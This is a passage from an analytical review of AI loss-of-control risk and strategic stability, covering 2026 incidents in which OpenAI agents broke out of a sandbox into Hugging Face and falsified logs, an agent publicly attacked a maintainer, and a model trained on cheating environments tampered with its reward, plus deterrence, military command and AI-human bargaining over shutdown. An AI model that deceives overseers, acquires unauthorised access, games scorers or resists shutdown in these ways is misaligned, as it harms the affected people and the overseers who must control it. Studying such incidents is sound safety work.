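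Instrumentalists can also point out that no system has been shown to hold lasting aims of its own. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, and they were easy to divert. One agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and stopped, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. That looks more like obeying the wrong source than pursuing a settled purpose. Their cooperation may also be a product of training, since OpenAI trains some models to work in groups and thinks the habit carried over to settings where it did not belong.

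The agents weren't plotting against people either, as far as investigators could tell. They worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, but they did this to deceive an imagined scorer. At least 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained some falsified output. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The writer Cal Newport goes further in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* and warns against treating the agents' written reasoning as the thoughts of a plotting mind.

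This strong case explains most of how the attack became possible, but it explains less well why the agents went ahead after recognising that they should not.

### The case for an agent

One of OpenAI's agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face. METR's investigators found many similar remarks and no case in which an agent concluded that the hacking was an intended part of its task. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. Their refusals suggest that the software did not simply lack the relevant information, since agents on the same message board could work out that the attack was wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He did not mean that the model had developed malicious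 goals.

The agents also adapted. When OpenAI's repairs wiped their messages, they built another board by a different method, and after Hugging Face shut them out, agents went further into OpenAI's own network. The same thing can happen outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer who maintained a public software library rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, whereas a program with a bug would have submitted the same code again.

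Sharing what they learned made the agents much harder to contain. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If the agents cannot communicate, an average of about one gets through. If a successful agent posts its method and all the others can use it, the average rises to about 840. The barrier is equally strong in both cases. Someone who tested it with one agent at a time would measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent and might reasonably approve it.

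Some behaviour went beyond the assigned tasks. According to OpenAI, certain agents stopped working on their own problems and collected access and credentials that might help the group. This resembles the step in the misalignment argument where a system seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal. Other agents ended their own runs so that the rest could learn something about the scorer. An instrument built to maximise its own score should not do that. However, many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

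AISI's case is stronger evidence of deception because the target was a real person. The agent edited the record after a public challenge, which amounts to a false denial, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look unsolvable, but in others the agent misbehaved when it could have succeeded honestly. AISI has mixed evidence about whether the agent thought the people it was deceiving were real. If it believed they were part of the exercise, the deception was closer to bluffing in a game.

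Anthropic's most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward that. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

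Both sides can cite this result. An instrumentalist would say that bad training tasks caused the damage and that engineers can remove them. Anthropic did stop all changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, and it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for repair. But the model had learned more than how to cheat at 80 tasks. It was willing to do harm for a high score in situations those tasks had not covered, which is roughly what alignment researchers mean by a goal nobody intended. This disposition was the same from one simulation to the next, although the experiment does not show that the model had any aim beyond scoring well.

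On balance, the agent view better predicts the behaviour in these incidents, even if the agents' aims were borrowed and short-lived. A commander who expected the agents to follow their instructions would have been wrong about hundreds of them. The instrumentalists are right that people could still stop all of these systems and that developers had neglected simple precautions. Their remedies should come first because they are available now. But those remedies have not been tested against an agent trying to defeat them specifically, since most of the deception in July was aimed at a scorer that did not exist.

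### How investigators could tell the difference

Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. If the agents were badly specified instruments, the behaviour should disappear when they have solvable tasks and clear limits. If training has given a model a broader disposition, the behaviour should reappear in a different form when the task changes. Anthropic is rerunning its models with small changes to the environment and using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what the models took to be real.

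The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could not establish how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions distinguish a faulty tool from an agent with a dangerous disposition, but both were outside the inquiry's agreed scope. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. They received about 1,300 transcripts, so long that they had to rely heavily on AI tools they considered often unreliable. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data after serious incidents.

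A government responding to an intrusion can't wait for such a study. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, recalls that Hugging Face treated the intruder as an unknown outside adversary. Many of the experts he spoke to assumed a foreign government was probing the company's defences. The attack was skilled and purposeful, and for five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, nobody outside OpenAI had a public explanation that did not involve a human attacker.

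## What strategic analysis adds to the misalignment argument

A government that mistook an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face for a foreign attack might retaliate while the company responsible could still switch off its agents. The four-step misalignment argument omits this risk because it doesn't consider a second state. Security analysts have studied other states, wars and military command for decades. Some of their work suggests that loss of control is more dangerous than the misalignment argument alone implies, and some suggests ways to prevent it.

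### Sabotage before a system escapes

In the misalignment argument, the point of no return comes when a system is too capable for people to correct, but a rival state has reason to act well before then. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence unopposed, because the builder could dominate the others if it kept control of the system and would endanger them if it lost control. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

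The threats form an escalation ladder, in which a state would first spy on the project, then move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss this ladder in advance, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They consider it the most likely route to a decisive lead, and also a likely way to lose control, since people would oversee very little of the work.

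Whether a state would really attack depends on what its leaders believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage has a 40 percent chance of stopping a rival's project and a 10 percent chance of starting a war. War and domination by the rival each count as a loss of 100. Leaders who see a 20 percent chance of domination can expect sabotage to prevent a loss of

0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8,

at an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so they hold back. Now suppose they also see a separate 15 percent chance that the rival will lose control of its system, with equally bad results for them. Sabotage then prevents a loss of 14, and they attack. Even an ally that had no fear of domination would attack if it put the chance of lost control above 25 percent.

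*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival, and sets out the variables that shape the risk. Import AI summarised the answer in a later version of the paper as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It also noted that anyone who advises governments faces an awkward choice, because explaining how much AI could change the world may tempt leaders to strike. In the example above, a warning about misalignment has the same effect, although whoever gave it presumably wanted to make the world safer.

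States have attacked laboratories and computers before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, so the bombing shows that data centres are military targets but is weak evidence of whether a state would start a war over one.

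### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because an attack is unmistakable and retaliation is nearly certain. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions behind that success and doubt that AI meets them. The table pairs their doubts with Hendrycks and Khoja's replies.

| What made nuclear deterrence work | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
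|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Progress is gradual, so no single step is obviously too far | Fully autonomous AI research is a usable line, and talks can refine it |
| Visible attacks | Developers might hide or disperse their projects | Frontier data centres are huge, hot and hard to bury |
| A known attacker | AI could imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who did it |
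| Retaliatory forces that survive | Nobody knows what an AI attack could disable | MAIM relies on stopping a project, not on retaliating |
| Retaliation that almost surely succeeds | The victim could rebuild, or train its models elsewhere | Security is lax and chip supply chains are fragile |
| Weapons that cannot launch themselves | AI might escape human control | This gives every state a reason to stop a reckless project |
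| Rules that both sides understand | Few governments think in these terms yet | Norms will change as officials grasp the danger |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM is closer to preemption than to retaliation, so it can do without some of these conditions. But the state whose data centre is attacked may still retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of such a response. Anonymity would protect a saboteur, but it would also undermine the escalation ladder. Each step is meant to show the rival that someone objects, and an engineer who finds a ruined cooling system may conclude only that a pump failed.

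The red line is also hard to apply. A laboratory whose agents do 90 percent of the research one year and 95 percent the next has not obviously crossed it. Even if everyone agreed on the line, a rival would have to see the crossing in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns of both missing an advance that lets one country dominate and sabotaging a project that was doing nothing unusual. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years, which would leave time to act.

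The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises what seems to be the hardest objection. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, while a state that defies it loses the programme only if the sabotage works, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful without stopping the race, because a defiant state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal how determined it was. This is a fair defence of the much more modest claim that the threat can slow a determined rival, rather than deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the dangers of poor intelligence and early attacks come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is probably true, but a government that announces it will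 sabotage rivals has to plan for doing so, and those plans can go wrong.

All of this assumes that superintelligence would let one state overpower another that has nuclear weapons. James Fearon doubts this in "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution", his chapter in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could protect their submarines from detection and their missiles from interception, using countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite him among sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view, noting that military planners have long considered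 using a first strike to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces.

If Fearon is right, the best reason for sabotage disappears, at least between nuclear powers. In the invented example, leaders who put the chance of domination at zero would still face the 15 percent chance of lost control, but sabotage would prevent a loss of only 6. This argument would affect only leaders who believed it, however. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

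Other RAND analysts prefer making a rival's lead less frightening to threatening to destroy it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. This resilience resembles Horowitz's second-strike thesis, since a state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic about it. But resilience is awkward to combine with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain easy to wreck.

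Neither approach makes a misaligned system safer. Sabotage might even make one more dangerous, for instance if a cyberattack disabled a laboratory's monitoring but left its AI agents running. Here the strategists mainly add a point about timing. An alignment researcher may picture a company with a few years to study a worrying system, but strategists have given good reasons to think other governments would not leave the company alone for that long.

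### Catastrophe without misalignment

Even if alignment were solved and every AI system did what its owner wanted, owners could still want terrible things. A state might order its obedient superintelligence to disarm everyone else, which is half of what worries Hendrycks and colleagues. A flash war could also start without any owner wanting it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) warn in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that coordination failures and unintended escalation can arise purely from interactions between systems, even when none is misaligned and nobody intends harm.

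Some made-up figures show why this matters for anyone deciding what to work on. Let the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment be 10 percent and the independent chance of a catastrophic war between well-controlled forces be 5 percent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%.

If alignment research cuts the risk from misalignment from 10 percent to 1 percent, the total risk falls to about 6 percent, which is a large improvement. Most of the remaining risk is from war, which further progress on alignment won't reduce. Generals who trust their aligned systems may also hand more of the fighting over to them. If that raised the chance of war from 5 to 14 percent, the total risk would be 14.9 percent, erasing the whole benefit.

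An aligned adviser might also lower the risk of escalation by telling a president candidly that an alarm is probably false. Nobody knows whether this effect would be larger than the opposite one.

Rivals will have trouble reassuring one another even if their AI systems are safe, because a government could be unable to prove that its system is aligned or purely defensive. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find that current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models in military use will reduce risk while taking account of how nations respond to each other. They draw a comparison with a Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They have no comparable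 instrument for determining what an AI system will do, and experts would not all accept the evidence from today's interpretability methods.

Alignment researchers could fairly say they already knew this. Shah and colleagues set structural risks apart from misalignment and did not claim that solving one would solve the other. The strategists' point corrects anyone who treats alignment as enough, but it leaves the misalignment argument unchanged. The two risks also differ in what people can do afterwards. After a limited war between forces that people still control, the survivors can sign a ceasefire and their machines will obey it. That may not be possible with a system that has escaped correction, although the difference would matter little after a full nuclear exchange.

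### Misaligned systems in wartime

The race to cut safety testing already links rivalry to misalignment, as the testing game showed. Kempkey and colleagues examine what happens once war begins, including in civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states or armed groups, which most writers on AI ignore. They ask whether such wars could rival great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk. Their evidence is strongest for smaller wars that draw in great powers. Loss of control is the most speculative part of the paper, and they refuse to put numbers on it because the numbers would look more precise than they are.

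They use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system acts with substantial autonomy and pursues objectives its operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. They see three ways war could make loss of control more likely or more harmful.

**Deployment.** A government that is losing a war is short of time and money, so it may connect a less aligned system to its command, logistics or intelligence if a better-aligned one is slower or costs more. Long wars add to the pressure because every month of delay is expensive. On the other hand, a general whose life depends on a weapon may prefer an unexciting one that works. Kempkey and colleagues also admit that ordinary commercial competition might put just as much pressure on developers.

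Researchers use **affordances** to mean what a system is able and allowed to do. A state that has lost many officials to years of fighting may let AI fill their jobs. A misaligned system in such a job would read sensitive messages, issue commands and act without anyone's approval, and fewer people would be left to notice. But AI could also keep better records and reduce corruption, which might improve oversight. The effect on oversight depends on whether AI helps the remaining officials or replaces them.

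War can make AI loss of control harder to detect and mitigate. Leaders who believe that an early lead in AI will win the war may build it into everything, after which removing it is slow and costly. Many systems run by different factions can also fail together in ways nobody planned. Outsiders may not see what is happening in a war zone, and if they do, they may not be able to tell that AI caused it. Even if they can, perhaps nobody has the undisputed authority to go in and shut the AI down, or can do so safely.

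The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much this last problem could matter. OpenAI owned the computers and could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. If the same agents had been running on servers in a city that two militias were fighting over, satellite pictures and open-source investigators might have revealed that something was wrong, but nobody could have reached the building to stop them.

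War could raise the danger even if armies became more careful about what they deployed. In an invented example, a misaligned system in peacetime has a 10 percent chance of getting into a critical role, a 20 percent chance of gaining dangerous powers there, and a 10 percent chance of then escaping correction. The chance of all three is 0.2 percent. In a war, caution halves the first chance to 5 percent, but the second rises to 40 percent and the third to 30 percent, so the combined chance triples to 0.6 percent. A reader who thinks war would improve oversight could choose figures that give the opposite result.

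Kempkey and colleagues name four things they would need to know: whether alignment reduces capability in practice, whether wartime leaders prefer predictable systems to powerful ones, whether AI strengthens or weakens institutions, and how many decision-makers believe in an early military advantage. Their whole argument also depends on smaller states and armed groups getting AI capable enough to be dangerous. These groups could get it through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when. They recommend further research on loss of control and don't present their argument as a finding, which seems right. They give a good list of things that could go wrong, but there is almost no evidence yet about how often those things would happen.

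### Safeguards from nuclear command

Armed forces have long experience of keeping enormous power under the control of a few people. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) asks which of the military's methods would also work on an army of machines.

When a general orders the capture of an island, officers below turn that into smaller orders, down to the course of a single ship. They nearly always do as they are told, but any of them can question an order that makes no sense given local conditions, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. This makes it hard for one corrupt or deceived commander to turn the whole force to his own purposes.

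Automation removes these people one layer at a time. In programmes such as the US Air Force's, one crewed aircraft already directs several "loyal wingman" drones, each replacing a pilot who might have hesitated. Next, a lead machine takes a broad order to suppress the air defences in an area and divides the work among a swarm. If this continues, a single person may end up commanding a fully automated force that obeys every order. A hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned system would then have to capture only that command position to control the whole force.

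Torges describes three kinds of protection that nuclear states have developed for a similar problem. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which armed forces ensure with cryptographic codes and hardened communications. Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or machine can reach, and avoids weaknesses common to every part. Soundness of command is a check on the order itself, which could mean requiring more than one party to agree before the force can act, or letting lower units refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

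Containment can greatly reduce the chance that an attacker takes control of a force. If one command node controls the whole force, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of capturing that node has the same chance of controlling everything. If the force is divided among ten nodes, each equally vulnerable but independent, the chance of capturing six or more is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten run the same model with the same hidden objective, the chance goes back up to 10 percent, so different software matters as much as separate commands.

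Commanders have strong reasons to want integrity and containment, because both stop other people from taking their forces away. Soundness of command limits the commanders themselves. A president who accepts it can no longer act without a second party's agreement, and the decision to accept it is usually his. He may also sincerely worry that the second party will block a necessary order in an emergency. In some countries a legislature could impose the rule, but this is hardest where one person already holds too much power, which is also where a coup is most likely.

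This leaves a gap for misaligned systems in particular. Torges counts them among the threats that integrity and containment protect against. Containment clearly helps, but integrity helps less, because a code only proves that an order came from the right machine. If that machine has a goal of its own, the code will still be valid. Someone would have to judge whether the order was a good one, which is the job of the safeguard that commanders resist.

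Letting machines refuse orders also sounds alarming to alignment researchers, who want AI systems to accept correction. The conflict is smaller if machines can refuse orders to use force but not orders to stand down. A drone could refuse to fire on a crowd, for example, but never refuse to land. Even so, someone has to define which orders are unlawful, and a system with an unintended objective might find legal objections to any order that interfered with that objective.

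The nuclear record is encouraging, but it is an imperfect guide to how safeguards would hold up in an automated army. Warheads sit still for decades and cannot plan. An automated army would move every day and its software would change often, so its safeguards would have far more chances to fail.

### Bargaining with an AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies to people and AI a strategic theory of the kind usually applied to two states. The AI in his argument has goals that conflict with human ones, can anticipate what people will do, and has roughly human-level power. It does not need a government, since civil wars and guerrilla wars can start without one.

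The strategic analysis uses a bargaining model that Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides are dividing resources worth 1. If each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of them, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any settlement that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war, so conflicting goals alone do not explain a war, and something must also prevent the settlement.

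The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70 percent, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of 1 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI, because multiple-choice test scores are very weak evidence of fighting ability and there is no past war with AI to learn from. He also expects some people to see AI as a docile servant and assume they would certainly win.

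Another is that the balance of power may be shifting. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that each of two years brings resources worth 1. People have a 90 percent chance of winning a war this year but would have only 10 percent next year. Fighting now, at the cost of a fifth of both years' resources, is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44

to them. If they keep the peace, the best they can hope for is everything this year and 0.28 next year, when the AI could expect 0.72 from a war and would accept nothing less. That comes to 1.28, so they attack. The AI may promise to be generous next year, but nothing would hold it to the promise. If limits on AI progress kept people's chance at 70 percent, the same bargain this year would make peace worth at least 1.56, and they would have no reason to fight.

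An AI system also has a strategic reason to resist shutdown, beyond the one in the misalignment argument. In Goldstein's terms, agreeing to an off switch would weaken the system in every later negotiation, just as allowing it to improve itself would weaken people. Neither side can easily compromise on something that decides who will win the next dispute.

A war between humans and AI might be hard to limit. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Goldstein argues that enemies stop at lines both can recognise, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. These lines work best when they protect something on each side. But AI might have no civilians that humans could spare in return for their own, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

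His remedies follow from the causes. People could measure AI capabilities better, cap their growth, and give AI systems property rights so that they gain from trade. He even suggests giving them territory, perhaps Antarctica. The first two remedies fit the misalignment argument well. Property and territory are much riskier because they would give a system with unintended goals more resources to resist correction, which might cause the shift in power that makes bargains fail.

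Two later papers are also pessimistic. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people choose whether to trust an AGI or try to shut it down first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If a trusted AGI would do at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, the only equilibrium is conflict. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to the hope that people will keep some bargaining power because AI will go on needing them. It notes that the theory applies even without open negotiation.

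Goldstein accepts that his model fails for an AI vastly stronger than people, since a human who steps on an anthill has no need to bargain with the ants. The model therefore covers a middle range of AI power, and if AI improves quickly, that period may be short. A reader of his LessWrong post, also called *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, objected that AI doom might be more like an asteroid than a rival, and that learning to negotiate is a small part of the ants' problem.

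People may also not realize they are in a conflict with a misaligned system, because the system may be hiding its goals. They cannot offer terms to an opponent they do not know they have.

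## Does the escalation framing lead to the misalignment argument or weaken it?

Officials will look for a hidden opponent of that kind only if someone has persuaded them that an AI system could be one. Some people hope the escalation framing will lead governments to accept this idea, because it starts from dangers that governments already take seriously. Others fear that governments will deal with those dangers and stop there.

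### The case that it leads there

A defence ministry that has studied the Patriot shootdowns already accepts that a machine can do something no commander wanted, and that a good test record can mislead. It only has to accept one more thing, that a machine can do harm because of the objective it is pursuing. Even Rendall and colleagues, who criticise how their discipline treats AI, give a reason to think familiarity matters, since they expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

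A US Senate bill shows how an existing institution can take on AI loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The bill's definition of loss of control includes an AI system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts attempts to shut it down. The Department of Energy, which also looks after America's nuclear warheads, would evaluate such dangers.

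Many of the remedies overlap too. A government that sets up incident reporting, realistic test ranges and reliable off switches because it fears an accidental war will also have them if a system turns out to be misaligned. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to align one has good reason to share the method.

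The precedent of sharing warhead locks is encouraging but imperfect. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, so a government might hesitate to give it away.

Supporters also hope that trust built on nuclear issues will carry over. Scharre made a version of this argument at a March 2021 panel, recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). He called a public promise not to let machines decide on nuclear launches a "bare minimum" and a good place to start. He said that if rivals couldn't agree on that, he didn't know how they would agree on anything harder.

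Later events fit his hope, but they don't show that the nuclear statement helped to produce the talks on AI. Biden and Xi made that statement in November 2024, and in May 2026 the leaders of the two countries discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026). By then America had a different president, and AI had become far more capable. Medeiros's account even suggests the opposite, since he thought China was more willing to discuss AI than nuclear arms.

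### The case that it weakens the argument

The 2021 panel also gives some support to the pessimists. It discussed a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress. The report's first confidence-building recommendation was that the United States affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Helen Toner of CSET called this "a complete no brainer". The report also had a chapter on the difficulty of testing AI, but Toner had noticed that people were talking more about the chapter on getting the Pentagon ready for AI as fast as possible. Scharre thought senior leaders were largely telling people to "jam your foot on the accelerator" and work out the testing later.

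The nuclear recommendation became policy within two years. The commission took up some of Horowitz and Scharre's ideas, but the autonomous incidents agreement they wanted has not become policy. The promise governments made covers only nuclear weapons, so it would not have applied to any of the AI agents that broke into computer systems in 2026.

One exchange on the panel suggests why the nuclear promise came first. Toner compared the promise to Richard Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Horowitz answered that Nixon's decision had been easy, because a country with nuclear weapons had no need of biological ones. Horowitz's second-strike thesis similarly implies that the United States promised not to do something it had little wish to do. Such a promise is still worth having, but it is weak evidence that governments will accept limits on systems they do want.

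The second complaint is that governments treat a problem about goals as a matter of testing. CSET made this easy by using the term "specification" and by offering the same remedies for sensor errors and wrong objectives. An official with a funded test range may reasonably believe that somebody is dealing with the problem, even though a system that recognises tests could pass all of them.

Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has led to complacency about deterrence, and they describe a related danger that apparent success in aligning AI might make governments and companies complacent too. A promise that humans will stay in control could have the same effect long before anyone solves the alignment problem.

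These arguments show that the familiar part of the problem got attention first, but not that it took attention away from misalignment, which might have got none in 2021 anyway. Trump's June 2026 memorandum is also evidence against the pessimists, since it made steerability a research priority before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack.

### Rendall and colleagues on their own discipline

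In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that international relations scholars had focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, meaning systems restricted to specific domains. This focus excludes most of the misalignment argument from the start, because a program that can only classify missile launches has little opportunity to seek power or deceive anyone. That is why Rendall and colleagues call work that ignores loss of control drastically incomplete, even if it analyzes crises and deterrence well.

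Rendall and colleagues find a more explicit dismissal in Fearon's chapter on nuclear deterrence, where Fearon asks how anyone can "constructively define something" that by hypothesis people cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger.

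The example of viruses answers Fearon if he meant that superintelligence is unlikely. He may have meant only that nobody can say much useful about it, and the example is a weaker reply to that claim. A doctor in 1700 who suspected that invisible agents caused disease would still have struggled to design a vaccine. But he could have isolated the sick, and some precautions against AI, such as limiting what a system can access, need equally little theory.

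The complaint about narrow AI is weaker than it was, because the Perry World House and RAND volume that contains Fearon's chapter is about AGI, and Horowitz was one of its editors. But a scholar can write about AGI without accepting the misalignment argument, and can still be asking mainly how states will treat each other. According to Perry World House and RAND, the contributors considered whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race to build it. The subtitle of Sarah Kreps's chapter is about how accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability.

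### Whether talk of rivalry feeds the race

A third worry is that the escalation framing does harm even if it changes nobody's mind about misalignment. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous in itself, and that believing in a race could help to start one, which would bring dangers of its own.

The testing game from the discussion of rivalry shows how this could work. When the loss from an accident is 17, each state does best to copy the other. A state should then test its weapons if it thinks the chance that its rival is skipping tests is below about 59 percent. Suppose its leaders put that chance at 50 percent, and a year of speeches about the race raises their estimate to 65 percent. They will now skip their own tests, although the rival has changed nothing. When the rival finds out, it has good reason to skip tests too, which would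 make the speeches accurate.

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, in his 2026 chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that the United States has consistently raced, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips. But American rhetoric is competitive: in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

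People who study strategic stability aren't to blame for all of this. Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race in the usual sense, and most of the measures he and Horowitz propose are meant to calm rivals. The worry applies better to Hal Brands, who edited *Geopolitics of AI* (2026). Alnajar's review of the book quotes him as calling American advantage "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era". If China's leaders reached the same conclusion about Chinese advantage, both countries would have to race to feel stable.

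The misalignment argument can also feed a race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues more broadly that people who warned that AGI was near, hoping to slow it down, only sped it up. Whatever the size of this effect, ambitious leaders also learn from such warnings that the technology is powerful.

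### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

The optimists' best example comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that has worked on AI in nuclear command. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors at IST took indications and warning, a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, and applied it to AI. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if seen, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that policymakers already know the method, which should help them ask the right questions.

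There are seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- deception
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an objective that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
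- drift, the gradual loss of alignment during use.

All seven describe the AI system, and none requires a rival state. Steven Kelly, a former staff member of the US National Security Council, says the danger "isn't about one country gaining advantage over another". IST therefore applied the analysts' method to a different subject.

The indicators feed into six levels, modelled partly on DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness.

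| Level | What puts a case there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern of incidents, two or more indicators in one system, or indications that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
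| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

The Institute for Security and Technology published the scale in February 2026 and declined to say where the world stood on it. Six months later, its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2, because the behaviour had reached real systems instead of staying inside a test and because all the cases shared one indicator, the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

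Level 2 looks too low by the scale's own wording. IST found two indicators in the OpenAI agents, which is enough for Level 3. It found three in the British case, where the agent had also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The British case belongs at Level 4 if any one item in the first part of that level is enough. If all of them are required, Level 3 would still apply, because the British institute found no resulting harm.

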